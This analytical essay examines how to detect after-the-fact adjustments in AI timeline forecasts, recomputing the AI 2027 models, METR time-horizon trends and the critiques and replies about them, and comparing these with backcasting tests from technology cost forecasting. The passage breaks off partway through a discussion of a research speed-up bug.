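# Detecting After-the-Fact Adjustments in Technology and AI Timeline Forecasts

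## What counts as a post-hoc adjustment, and when is one legitimate?

Technology forecasters estimate when a technology will reach a given level of performance, cost or use. They often do this by fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it until it reaches that level. The date they publish often differs from the one the curve gives. Forecasters add months for delays, reset a growth rate that looks too fast, leave out a measurement they distrust, or replace the model's result with their own estimate. Researchers who study business forecasting call this judgmental adjustment, and economists use a closely related method called intercept correction.

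AI timelines are forecasts of when AI systems will reach milestones such as the full automation of programming. They depend heavily on judgment because they extrapolate well beyond the few years of available data. The best-known recent example is AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025 together with its timelines models. Some changes made by hand improve a forecast, while others make it agree with a date or trend that people already expected, and a reader who sees only the result may be unable to tell which kind was made.

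The baseline extrapolation is the forecast that comes from extending a fitted trend, before anyone changes it by hand. A post-hoc adjustment is a change to the data, model or output that someone makes after seeing the baseline result or the data the forecast has to match. For example, a growth rate that a forecaster picks by judgment before running the model is an assumption, even if a poor one, but it is a post-hoc adjustment if they pick it because the first run gave an odd date.

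### The trend underneath

Most recent AI timelines rely on the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organization that tests the capabilities of AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software and machine learning, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. They then ran AI systems on the same tasks and fitted a curve for each system relating its chance of success to the time a task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon was four to six times shorter. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 2-hour horizon measures how hard the task is, not how long the system works. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

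The horizons of leading systems from 2019 to 2025 fell close to a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date, with a doubling time of 207 days. If $H_0$ is today's horizon and $T$ the doubling time, the horizon after time $t$ is $H_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$, and it reaches a target $H^*$ after $T \log_2(H^*/H_0)$. With this nearly pure baseline extrapolation, Kwa and colleagues put a horizon of one working month (167 hours) at around mid-2029. They call the extrapolation naive and expect real forecasts to miss by more than its error bars suggest.

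Growth is superexponential when the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. One branch of the AI 2027 model made each doubling 10% shorter than the one before. titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out what this implies. If the first doubling takes $T_0$ and each later one is shorter by a fraction $\alpha$, then $n$ doublings take

$$T_0 \, \frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}$$

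and this total never exceeds $T_0/\alpha$, however large $n$ becomes. With AI 2027's central values of 4.5 months and 10%, the curve reaches infinity 45 months after the start, whatever the starting horizon and whatever the target. There is an argument for some bend of this kind. An AI that could do every task human experts can do, at the stated success rate, would have an infinite horizon, so if such a system ever arrives the trend must have outrun an exponential by then. The argument does not supply the 10%, or the date at which the bending starts.

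Effective compute is the computing power used to train an AI system, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that computing power currently grows 2.6-fold a year and the gain from algorithms 5-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. "Superexponential" can describe the horizon's growth against either effective compute or calendar time. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* uses the word to mean that the horizon rises faster than exponentially as the logarithm of effective compute increases. A horizon plotted against calendar time can also bend upward because AI tools speed up research and make effective compute itself grow faster.

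### Where a forecaster can intervene

The simplest intervention is an offset, a constant that the forecaster adds to the date or multiplies into a quantity used to calculate it. AI 2027's horizon model added a few months after the target horizon was reached, to allow time for the new system to become cheap. Even a large multiplier can have a small effect on the date, because on an exponential trend, multiplying the quantity by a constant delays the date by a fixed amount of time. At METR's assumed 13-fold yearly growth, raising the compute requirement tenfold adds only about eleven months.

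Resetting a growth parameter shifts the forecast date far more than resetting the starting value. Kwa and colleagues started from a horizon of 39 minutes and found that halving it delayed the forecast date for a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delayed it by 4.8 years.

Changing the shape of the curve can shift a forecast just as much. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to the AI 2027 models, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, replaced the superexponential curve with a plain exponential and left his other settings alone. His forecast for the arrival of an automated coder, an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff, moved five years later, to 2034. He then kept the exponential but used the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, which brought the forecast back to 2030 and reversed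 most of the delay.

A forecaster can also change the target without changing the curve. The two main forecasters behind AI 2027's timelines disagreed about what horizon would correspond to a superhuman coder, an AI that does any coding task the best company engineer does, much faster and cheaper. Nikola Jurkovic put it at 1.5 months and Eli Lifland at 10 years, a factor of 80, or a little over six doublings. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, moving from the lower target to the higher one delays the forecast by about 28 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the delay is less than eight months, because the doublings have become so short by then. The same change of target can therefore have a large or trivial effect, depending on the curve.

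Forecasters can also adjust the data. Dropping or moving a point changes the fitted slope, and therefore the forecast, without any visible change to the model. When METR (2026) revised its task suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR published the old and new estimates side by side and gave its reasons for the revision.

The last type of adjustment is the override, which changes the final dates or probabilities without changing the model behind them. AI forecasters usually call the result their all-things-considered view.

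### An invented example

Suppose the best AI system has a time horizon of 1 hour, the horizon doubles every 4 months, and some milestone requires a horizon of 128 hours. Since 128 is $2^7$, reaching the milestone takes seven doublings, or 28 months. A forecaster who thinks this is too soon could add roughly half a year in several ways.

| Change to the model | Arrival | Horizon at month 12 | Horizon at month 24 |
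|---|---|---|---|
| None | month 28 | 8 hours | 64 hours |
| 6 months added after the target horizon | month 34 | 8 hours | 64 hours |
| Doubling time of 5 months | month 35 | 5.3 hours | 27.9 hours |
| Target of 512 hours | month 36 | 8 hours | 64 hours |
| First doubling 6.5 months, each later one 10% shorter | month 34 | 3.8 hours | 20.7 hours |

All four altered models reach the milestone within two months of each other, so a reader cannot tell from the final date which change the forecaster made, or whether there was one. The intermediate predictions do differ, and after a year the horizon is still 8 hours in the model with the offset but about 5.3 hours in the slower model. Someone who has these predictions can therefore check the forecast long before the milestone is due and see where the extra months came from.

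The offset and the higher target produce identical horizons throughout and differ only over what a 128-hour system can do, so telling them apart requires a definition of the milestone that the forecaster wrote down beforehand. The timing of an offset also matters. If the six months represent a pause before progress resumes, the horizon at month 12 is only 2.8 hours. An override doesn't imply a path unless the forecaster specifies one.

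Measurement is the more practical obstacle. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. With an interval that wide, a single reading could not reliably distinguish 5.3 hours from 8. Several readings work better, since most of the error is common to all the models and affects the slope less than the level. Waiting for the paths to separate also has a limit, because METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the baseline in the example passes 16 hours at month 16.

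### Adjusted, disclosed, justified

People arguing about a suspicious forecast tend to conflate three questions: whether anyone adjusted it, whether they disclosed the adjustment, and whether they had a good reason for it. Almost any combination of answers is possible. For example, a forecaster can make a sound correction without disclosing it, or disclose an arbitrary one.

Lifland clearly disclosed his adjustment to the AI Futures Model's forecast. With his settings, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder. He published both that date and his adjusted forecast of mid-2032, and listed his reasons for the change. AI 2027 explained less about its all-things-considered forecast. According to titotal, its write-up said only that the adjustment accounted for geopolitics and macroeconomics, which is too little for readers to judge whether it was justified. AI 2027's second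 model also contained hand-set dates for when a benchmark would saturate. METR also discloses the direction of the choices in its simpler model, so readers can allow for them. It labels three assumptions as deliberately conservative, including that AI never automates all of AI research, and notes that another simplification pushes toward earlier dates.

Disclosure makes an adjustment checkable. Whether it is justified depends on four further things.

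The reason for an adjustment has to hold whatever date the baseline gave. Fildes and Goodwin, in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, contrast a gut feeling that a sales forecast looks wrong with the knowledge that next month's promotion is missing from the statistical forecast. The promotion would be a reason to raise the forecast even if the forecast already looked high. *Judgmental adjustments*, a section of an OTexts forecasting textbook, likewise recommends adjusting only for important information that the model lacks. It advises against correcting for a pattern the model supposedly missed, because people see patterns in noise. Much of the dispute over superexponential growth is about this distinction. One side believes it has extra knowledge about how horizons must behave, and the other thinks the first is reading a bend into a dozen data points.

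Adjustments based on intuition are hard to judge. The AI Futures Project defends making them to explicit models, arguing that a model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. That seems right, within limits. In *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting*, a review of 47 studies, Armstrong and Collopy found that combining judgment with statistics generally helps when the experts know the domain. But an intuition about how companies gather training data is different from an intuition that the forecast date should be later, which is a reaction to the result and so can't serve as an independent check on it.

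The reason for an adjustment has to determine its size. If a system needs six months of testing before release, the offset is six months. If the reason would support anything from one month to three years, something else determined the number. Lifland's override is weaker on this count. His two main grounds, the chance of unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data that the model leaves out, are real considerations, but neither yields a figure of about a year and a half.

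A forecaster should also be equally willing to adjust in either direction. Lifland does better on this test. Using the same model, he shifted his forecast of what happens after the automated coder toward faster progress, and raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%. A long run of adjustments in the same direction is a warning sign. OTexts describes an Australian committee whose experts adjusted tourism forecasts by consensus twice a year. Its published forecasts stayed too optimistic, and OTexts suggests the committee may have confused forecasts with targets.

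Finally, the adjustment needs to be tested later. Nigel Harvey, in Foresight's *When and How Should Statistical Forecasts be Judgmentally Adjusted?*, recommends keeping records that show whether past adjustments were too large or too small. Lifland cites a precedent in which he pushed an output of the AI 2027 model back from December 2028 to 2030, and he now thinks 2030 looks more right. But his evidence is mostly a newer model from the same group. The milestone had not arrived, so this is a much weaker test than an outcome would be.

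### Corrections and new evidence

Revising a forecast is not suspect in itself. In the invented example, suppose that several measurements around month 12 cluster near 5.3 hours. A forecaster who then changes the doubling time from 4 months to 5 is doing what forecasting requires. The new data prompted the change, the fit determined its size, and readings of 12 hours would have moved the date in the other direction. If the measurements cluster near 8 hours and the forecaster changes to 5 months anyway, the change needs some other justification.

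Repairs are legitimate for similar reasons. Outside critics, including titotal, found errors and weak points in AI 2027's horizon model. The AI Futures Project calculated that addressing them, along with making a few improvements of its own, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. A single bug in the code accounted for about nine months of that shift. Fixing a bug is legitimate whichever way it moves the date, but the search for bugs can be biased, because people look for mistakes when they dislike an answer and stop when they like it. Critics with no stake in the original date are some protection against this.

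Another sign of genuine updating is that nobody can predict its direction. A forecaster who expects, on average, to hold a higher probability next month already has grounds to raise it today. This rule is exact for probabilities but only approximate for medians. Kokotajlo's entry in the AI Futures Model fits this rule poorly. He wrote that private information pointed to shorter timelines and that he expected his next update to go that way, yet he kept his median where the model had put it. He also named evidence that readers could check. He would move toward earlier dates if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and toward later ones if it grew twofold or less.

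## Can the published forecast be recomputed from its stated inputs?

The most direct way to find an adjustment is to redo the calculation. A checker traces each number and curve in the forecast to its source in the text and code, and notes whether it was measured, fitted, calculated or typed in by the forecaster. The checker then reruns the model and compares the output with the published forecast. An adjustment shows up where the write-up implies that a value was calculated but the code has it typed in, or where no run of the code can produce a published curve.

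Some published figures can be checked with simple arithmetic. In its reply to titotal, the AI Futures Project calculated how fast the time horizon had grown since it published AI 2027's models, which it dated to April 1, 2025. The 80% horizon had risen from 15 minutes to 26 with the release of GPT-5 on August 7, which is 0.79 of a doubling. The project divided 3.2 months by 0.79 and got a doubling time of about 4 months, matching the recent fast trend. But April 1 to August 7 is 4.2 months, so the stated dates give a doubling time of 5.3 months, much slower than that trend. The error is in a footnote, and no forecast depends on it. It looks like a miscount, but an after-the-fact adjustment would also produce a number that doesn't follow from its inputs.

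### The two models behind AI 2027

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) presents two simulation models of when a superhuman coder will arrive. The forecaster supplies a range for each uncertain input. The program draws a random value from each range, calculates an arrival date, and repeats this thousands of times. The published median and 80% interval (the range containing the middle 80% of results) summarise the resulting dates.

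The time-horizon-extension model starts from the 15-minute 80% horizon that METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025. It calculates how long the horizon takes to grow to the forecaster's target, adds about four months for the system to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies' internal models are better than their released ones. It also shortens the wait to account for AI speeding up AI research. In Lifland's settings, research on algorithms runs about 1.1 times as fast as it would without AI help at the start of the simulation and 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives. In the model, half of all progress comes from algorithms and half from computing power, which AI does not speed up.

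The benchmarks-and-gaps model starts from RE-Bench, a METR test of AI systems on research-engineering tasks such as making training code run faster. The first step is to set a date for saturation, when AI systems score as well as the best human. From that date, the model repeats the horizon calculation, up to tasks of about half a working month, and adds the forecasters' direct estimates of how long AI will take to close the remaining gaps between benchmark tasks and real work. It then applies the same research speed-up and subtraction for in-house models. Lifland put considerably more weight on this model than on the simpler one.

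The public code makes the tracing fairly easy. In the repository, *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations* by uvafan, users type the inputs into a single parameter file, and each model has its own script. Tracing Lifland's main numbers gives this:

| Published item | Lifland's value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 15 minutes | METR's measurement |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months | Judgment, after weighing trends of 7, 3.5 and 2.5 months |
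| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years | Judgment |
| RE-Bench saturation | September 2025 to January 2031 | Judgment, next to a fitted curve |
| Horizon growth after saturation | 18 months | Calculated from inputs chosen by judgment |
| Remaining gaps to real work | 24.5 months in total | Judgment |
| Superhuman coder, horizon model | August 2027 | Calculated |
| Superhuman coder, benchmark model | December 2028 | Calculated |
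| Curve in the AI 2027 graph | reaches the milestone around March 2027 | Drawn outside both models |

Only the starting horizon is a measurement. Relying on judgment for the rest is reasonable, since nobody has data on the later steps, and Lifland and Jurkovic labelled most of the judgments as such. Readers could easily mistake the saturation date and the graph for something other than judgments.

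Most of the stated medians match their stated ranges. The ranges describe lognormal distributions, which have a long tail toward high values. The median of a lognormal is the geometric mean of the two ends of its 80% interval, so readers can calculate it from the range. Lifland's range for the required horizon, 1 month to 1,200 years, gives a median of exactly 10 years. Jurkovic's range, 16 to 4,000 hours, gives 253 hours, or 1.5 working months, as he stated. The doubling time is slightly off, because its range of 2.5 to 9 months gives a median of 4.7 months, but the text gives 4.5. Rounding explains this difference well enough. With steady exponential growth, it adds up to about four months over the 16 doublings between 15 minutes and 10 working years.

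A rerun won't match the published dates exactly. Lifland cautioned that medians from 5,000 simulations are accurate only to within a month or two. titotal also suspected that the code started each simulation on the day somebody ran it, in which case the same inputs would give different dates in June and September. The checker therefore has to decide beforehand how large a mismatch counts. A one-month difference in a median is within the expected error, but simulation noise can't explain a four-year difference at the end of an input range.

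### A fitted curve that the simulation never used

RE-Bench scores have no natural maximum, so Lifland and Jurkovic had to define saturation themselves. They defined it as an average score of 1.5 on five of the benchmark's seven tasks, their estimate of what the best human would score with eight hours per task. The median human attempt scored 0.66 in that time. The best AI system of early 2025 scored about 0.6 when allowed several tries per task.

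They then fitted a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that many benchmark scores follow:

$$S(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

where $L$ is the ceiling, $k$ the steepness and $t_0$ the date at which the score reaches half the ceiling. Going from a score of 0.6 to 1.5 takes

$$\frac{1}{k}\,\ln\frac{1.5\,(L - 0.6)}{0.6\,(L - 1.5)}$$

which grows without limit as the ceiling comes down toward 1.5. Early scores say almost nothing about $L$, so Lifland and Jurkovic assumed it. They gave it a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.25. This was higher than the 1.67 they had calculated by averaging METR's estimated ceilings for the individual tasks. At the same steepness, a ceiling of 1.67 makes the climb about 40% longer than a ceiling of 2.0, although refitting the curve would steepen it a little and take back part of that. About 2% of the assumed distribution lies below 1.5, where the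 benchmark never saturates at all.

titotal refitted the curve and let the computer choose the ceiling. The result was that AI systems had nearly reached their maximum already, far below human experts. titotal didn't believe this and offered it as proof that nobody can read a logistic ceiling from data that has not yet clearly begun to level off. Lifland and Jurkovic had written that changing the ceiling didn't change the forecast much, having tried values a quarter-point either side of 2.0, which moved the date by about half a year. With a ceiling of 1.4, titotal pointed out, the wait would be infinite. They have since added the words "within this range" to the sentence.

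The forecasters have the better argument about the ceiling itself. If the best human averages about 1.5, a curve that levels off far below that is wrong however well it fits the data, and the only way to fit a curve at all is to estimate the ceiling from outside the data. Because the forecasters stated their assumption, a reader who disagrees with it can also see how a different ceiling changes the forecast.

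The curve put saturation "sometime in 2026". titotal then looked for this result in the code and didn't find it. The simulation takes the saturation date from a variable called `t_sat_ci`, which holds an interval that each forecaster entered, and nothing in the program touches the RE-Bench scores. The three intervals are quite different:

| Source | 80% interval for saturation | Start, compared with the fit | End, compared with the fit |
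|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic fit | early 2026 to early 2027 | | |
| Lifland | September 2025 to January 2031 | a few months earlier | about four years later |
| Jurkovic | August 2025 to November 2026 | about half a year earlier | a few months earlier |

FutureSearch, a forecasting group that supplied a third set of estimates, used the same interval as Lifland. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, it said it roughly agreed with the AI 2027 forecasters on this step, so its later overall date doesn't provide a separate estimate of saturation.

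titotal at first called this the clearest falsehood in the write-up, on the grounds that the saturation date was missing from it. That was a mistake. The intervals were in a table in the RE-Bench section, and titotal apologised and withdrew the word, while maintaining that the write-up still implied that the curve fed the simulation. The AI Futures Project replied that the table came with a reason directly underneath, and that one fitted curve could hardly have given different forecasters different dates. It accepted that the text could have been clearer and reported adding a sentence to explain that the curve had informed the dates without fully determining them.

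The record supports the project on the narrow point. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, a copy of the write-up without the December 2025 edits, contains the same table and the same reason, so anyone who read that part carefully could tell that the dates were judgments. But titotal read the material closely enough to find the variable in the code and still missed the table, which suggests that less patient readers missed it too. They would have seen a section about fitting a curve, in a model named partly after the benchmark, and naturally concluded that the dates came from the curve.

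A similar problem affects the model's next step. The forecasters set the doubling time from saturation onward at about 3 months, shorter than the current 4.5 months, partly because growth might be superexponential and would have sped up by then. The code then uses the shorter doubling time in every simulation, including the ones labelled exponential, where growth by definition does not speed up. The AI Futures Project agreed that this was badly done, but said that this part of the model had little influence on the result. Its successor model has no RE-Bench step.

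### Does the change go the way the reason points?

Once a checker has found a hand-entered value and the reason for it, they can check whether the value moves the forecast in the direction the reason implies. If a forecaster says that the baseline extrapolation is too fast, the adjusted date should be later. The checker can apply this test without an opinion about AI progress, even when the reason is too vague to imply how large the adjustment should be.

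The reason given under the RE-Bench table was that the fitted curve probably overestimated the rate of progress slightly, because METR had reported no new best score in the first quarter of 2025. Saturation should therefore come a little later than the curve implied.

Medians are a better guide than the ends of the intervals, because a forecaster who is simply less certain will move one end earlier and the other later. titotal put the median wait for saturation at about 1.8 years in Lifland's settings and about 1 year in Jurkovic's. The middle of the fitted interval is around mid-2026. Lifland's median falls after that and Jurkovic's before it, whether the count starts in January or April 2025.

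Lifland's change went in the right direction, but the stated reason can't explain why his interval begins before the fit's. The AI Futures Project gave a second reason in its reply: Lifland thought the extrapolation contained too little uncertainty. This reason deserves some suspicion because it first appeared after criticism, but the original text supports it. Lifland and Jurkovic had noted there that the fit's interval reflected only uncertainty about the ceiling and wasn't meant to express what they believed. Together, the two reasons explain why Lifland's interval starts earlier and ends later than the fit's, but not why it ends in January 2031 in particular. One quiet quarter would justify a delay of months at most, so nearly all of the difference between the end dates depends on how uncertain Lifland felt.

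Jurkovic's median and both ends of his interval are earlier than the fit's, which is the opposite of what the reason in the write-up supports, although that reason is given for both forecasters. Extra uncertainty doesn't explain the change, because his interval is only about three months wider than the fit's, and widening an interval around the same middle would have moved its end later. He may have had a good reason, such as knowledge of unreleased systems, but neither the write-up nor the reply contains one. The effect on the forecast is small, because a shift of several months in the first step moves the final date by a similar amount, and the model's 80% interval for Jurkovic ran from 2025 to 2044.

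The direction test has to check a distribution's peak as well as its median when a claim is about the most likely date, which matters for how people quoted AI 2027. titotal noticed that both hand-entered distributions peak about half a year before the fitted one, even though Lifland's median is later. In a lognormal distribution, if the logarithm of the waiting time has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the median wait is $e^{\mu}$ and the most likely wait is $e^{\mu - \sigma^2}$. A forecaster who becomes less certain raises $\sigma$, which moves the peak earlier without changing the median. Lifland's extra uncertainty thus made an early saturation date the most likely one while moving half of the probability further away. The write-up's summary listed 2027 among the most likely years for a superhuman coder in every model, which is a claim about peaks. Most of the final peak's position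 probably comes from later steps, as titotal suspected, so the saturation dates alone don't explain why it fell in 2027.

### The graph

Far more people saw AI 2027's time horizon graph than read its model. The graph appeared in a note explaining why the scenario has a superhuman coder in early 2027. It showed a curve of 80% time horizons passing through the data points for measured AI systems, then rising steeply to reach years by March 2027. According to the caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the one before.

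titotal tested the curve against its caption by measuring the figure. Going from 8 seconds to 16 took about a year and a half, and going from 16 to 30 took about a year. The doubling time had shrunk by roughly a third in one step, more than twice what the caption allowed. The code contained no trace of the curve, and when titotal asked, Lifland confirmed that no run of the model had produced it and that he had meant it to give a rough sense of the forecast.

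The 15% didn't match the 10% in the model's superexponential branch either. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and no research speed-up, the horizon reaches Lifland's 10-year target after about 37 months at 10% and about 28 months at 15%. The graph also wrongly put its most recent measurement, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 30 minutes, one doubling above the 15 minutes that METR had measured and the model used. It omitted GPT-2 and GPT-3, the two earliest systems in METR's data. The forecasters told titotal that horizons that short were not meaningful. In reply, titotal said it was odd to discard GPT-3's 2 seconds and keep GPT-3.5's 8, especially as including the missing points made the curve look worse. Later versions of the graph restored both systems and corrected the Claude point.

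The AI Futures Project published a full account of the curve in late 2025. It had chosen the curve "to roughly get" the superhuman coder at the right time, using a required horizon close to Lifland's median. The 15% was in effect a crude allowance for AI speeding up research, which the simplified curve left out. The arrival date was therefore an input to the curve. This is acceptable for an illustration, because the scenario already had its date and the accompanying text presented the graph as capabilities progress within the scenario. Kokotajlo's own median at the time was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. However well the curve fits the earlier points, it isn't evidence that a superhuman coder will arrive in March 2027, because that date was used to draw it.

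While preparing the reply, the project also found a bug that explains titotal's measurements. The program had made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% easier, where it should have done this for each doubling of the horizon itself. On top of that it used an approximate formula,

$$y = e^{0.395\,t^{1.15}}$$

where $y$ is the height on the graph's logarithmic axis. The two functions differ in kind as well as in detail. The intended curve becomes infinite at a definite date, as the model's superexponential branch does, while the formula above rises very steeply but always stays finite. For months, then, people argued over a picture of a curve that lacked the most disputed property of the model it seemed to represent.

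Members of the AI 2027 team had meanwhile used the graph to judge new results. When OpenAI's newest models had longer horizons than METR's seven-month trend implied, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, said that they landed on the faster curve the team had predicted. Kokotajlo called the data consistent with the superexponential prediction but added that it was much too early to tell. titotal objected that matching a hand-drawn curve does not test the model.

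The project replied that the mistake meant "we understated our case". The published curve showed higher horizons in 2025 than the model did, even in the most typical of the simulations that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. New systems that landed on the published curve were therefore ahead of the model's actual path. If the team had shown that path, the same results would have looked like stronger support for early dates.

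It is true that a horizon above the expected path for March 2027 favours fast progress over slow. But it is much weaker support for the model, because results well above the model's central path also indicate that the path was too low. They suggest that the starting doubling time was too long, and the project conceded that the new results were mostly evidence about the speed of doubling and only slightly about whether it accelerates. The lead also didn't last. By the time GPT-5 came out in August, the horizon had been doubling every 5.3 to 7 months, depending on the starting date, which is slower than the model's 4.5 months. METR's later estimate of 131 days, or about 4.3 months, was back near the model's figure. Readings this close together are weak evidence for any particular growth curve.

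### Motive and accuracy

Recomputing a forecast can show that someone entered a number by hand, but not why. Lifland said he had planned to replace the simplified curve with a real model run but ran out of time before publication. The errors fit that explanation reasonably well, since they didn't all favor the same side. Leaving out GPT-2 and GPT-3 made the curve look better, while the bug in its formula made new results look less impressive relative to the model than they were. But the same errors would also fit a biased search for mistakes, and reading the code can't distinguish between the two explanations. titotal's comparison of the text and code also turned up the nine-month bug in the research speed-up, which nobody has suggested was deliberate.

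The test also doesn't show whether the typed-in value was better than the calculated one. Lifland's wide interval for RE-Bench may well be a more sensible forecast than a curve whose only source of uncertainty is an assumed ceiling. The saturation date will give some indication if someone applies the original definition, including its rule that the AI may cost no more than a human doing the same task. A date in 2028 would fall inside Lifland's interval and outside both Jurkovic's and the fit's. But a wide interval is more likely to contain the outcome, so a fair comparison would also have to reward precision, and a single benchmark would still be little evidence of either forecaster's judgment.

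A forecast can pass every check in this section and still contain an adjustment. If a forecaster tries different parameter values until the date looks right, then documents the last one, anyone can still recompute the forecast exactly.

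## Does the adjusted curve reproduce the past, and what does a good fit prove?

Examining the arithmetic won't reveal that kind of tuning. But a growth curve also gives values for past years, which a checker can compare with what happened.

### Backcasts and held-out tests

A backcast runs a model backward in time with its published settings. AI 2027's horizon model started from a 15-minute horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. GPT-3 came out 57 months, or 12.6 doublings, earlier. Halving 15 minutes 12.6 times gives a horizon of 0.14 seconds, but METR measured about 2 seconds. METR's long-run doubling time of about seven months gives 3 seconds. The plain 4.5-month curve is too low by a factor of 14, so a checker can tell that the forecasters replaced the historical growth rate with a faster one.

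A backcast can reveal only adjustments that change the curve before today. If a forecaster adds six months after the target horizon, raises the target or overrides the final date, the backcast stays the same.

The main weakness of checking a curve against past data is that the forecaster already knows the answer. If the curve gives 0.14 seconds where the measured value is 2 seconds, the forecaster can lengthen the early doubling times, add a parameter or leave GPT-3 off the chart, then publish a curve that passes close to the remaining points. The good fit then shows only that the forecaster kept making changes until the curve fit.

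A held-out test makes it harder to get a good fit just by adjusting the curve. The checker picks a past date, removes all later data, fits the model to the rest and scores its forecasts of the removed values, then repeats the test with other dates. Extra parameters that follow the noise in the early data usually make these forecasts worse, because the noise doesn't repeat. But a forecaster who remembers the removed data can still choose a type of curve that suits it, and any forecaster can run ten tests and report only the best one. Only measurements made after the forecaster has settled on a model rule out both problems.

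The choice of held-out data also matters. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems from METR's results on 228 tasks. They split the data into five parts and predicted each part from the other four. Earlier METR work gave each system its own flexible curve relating success to task length, but these curves failed to beat a simpler straight-line method on held-out data. Nguyen and Fithian used one flexible curve for all the systems, and it beat the straight-line method. They didn't use release dates in the fitting, so their test is about measurement and can't show whether the exponential trend will continue. They don't dispute that trend.

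### Forecasting 53 technologies from the past

For a test of trends themselves, the best evidence comes from outside AI. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for technologies such as transistors, solar panels, plastics and DNA sequencing. They modelled the logarithm of cost, $y_t$, as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

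Each year the log cost changes by a constant drift $\mu$, which is negative for an improving technology, plus a random shock $n_t$. The shocks accumulate, so a random-walk forecast starts from the current cost. If we instead extrapolate a line fitted through all the past costs, we assume that the cost will return to the line after a bad year. Farmer and Lafond found that the random-walk forecasts were more accurate on average, especially over short spans.

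The forecast for $\tau$ years ahead is the latest log cost plus $\tau$ times the average yearly change over the last $m$ changes. That average depends only on the first and last costs in the window, so the forecaster has very little to tune. Let $Q$ be the expected squared error of the forecast, with errors measured in multiples of the estimated yearly shock. Then

$$Q = \left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)\cdot\frac{m-1}{m-3}$$

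The $\tau$ in the brackets comes from future shocks, which would spoil the forecast even if the forecaster knew the true drift. The $\tau^2/m$ comes from misjudging the drift, an error that grows with every year of extrapolation. The last fraction allows for having to estimate the size of the shocks too. Taking square roots gives the typical error, in multiples of one year's shock:

| Years ahead | Fitted to 5 yearly changes | Fitted to 16 yearly changes |
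|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

These errors are large. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the yearly shock for a fast-improving technology was roughly three-quarters of its yearly improvement. A five-year forecast based on five yearly changes would typically be wrong by more than three years' worth of progress.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond took each possible year in each technology's record, fitted the model to the previous five changes, and forecast every later year up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. Neighbouring forecasts share data, so these amount to far fewer than 6,391 independent tests. To allow for this, they repeated the procedure on simulated technologies to see how much the results varied by chance. The errors grew with the forecast span about as predicted, and longer records gave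 better forecasts. Real progress was slightly slower than forecast over the longest spans, though the bias wasn't statistically significant for forecasts up to 11 years ahead.

Two of their choices used information that a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had. First, they started with 66 technologies and kept those whose costs clearly fell over their whole record, which excluded nuclear power, where costs rose. The test therefore shows how reliable trends are among technologies that did improve. Second, they found that the formula predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones, so they let shocks carry over from one year to the next and set the strength of this effect to 0.63 to match the observed errors. Averaging separate estimates for the technologies had given 0.25. They disclosed this post-hoc adjustment, and a single parameter is unlikely to match errors across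 20 forecast spans by chance.

The formula describes yearly costs, so its numbers don't transfer directly to AI time horizons. But if horizons also move like a random walk, misjudging the drift still becomes the larger of the two sources of error once the forecast covers a longer period than the data. METR's original trend was based on six years of data. The faster trend that lowered AI 2027's doubling time to 4.5 months was based on little more than one year, and the forecasters extended it for several years.

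Agreement between two extrapolations is weaker evidence than it seems. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on Wright's law, in which cost falls as cumulative production grows. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

### The backcast that exposed a bug

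titotal ran the research speed-up in AI 2027's model backward by giving the simulation a negative time step. In 2022, the overall speed of AI progress came out at about 0.6, where 1 is the speed without any help from AI. The model thus implied that researchers in 2022 had worked well below the speed they would have reached with no AI at all. It also implied that progress in early 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate in the write-up was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster.

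The problem was in how the code filled in values between the forecaster's two settings for the speed of algorithm research, which for Lifland were $s_0 = 1.1$ at the start and $s_1 = 8.5$ at the superhuman coder. If $f$ is the fraction of the required progress already made, the code calculated

$$s(f) = s_0^{\,1-f}\, s_1^{\,f}$$

but Lifland had intended

$$s(f) = 1 + (s_0-1)^{1-f}\,(s_1-1)^{f}$$

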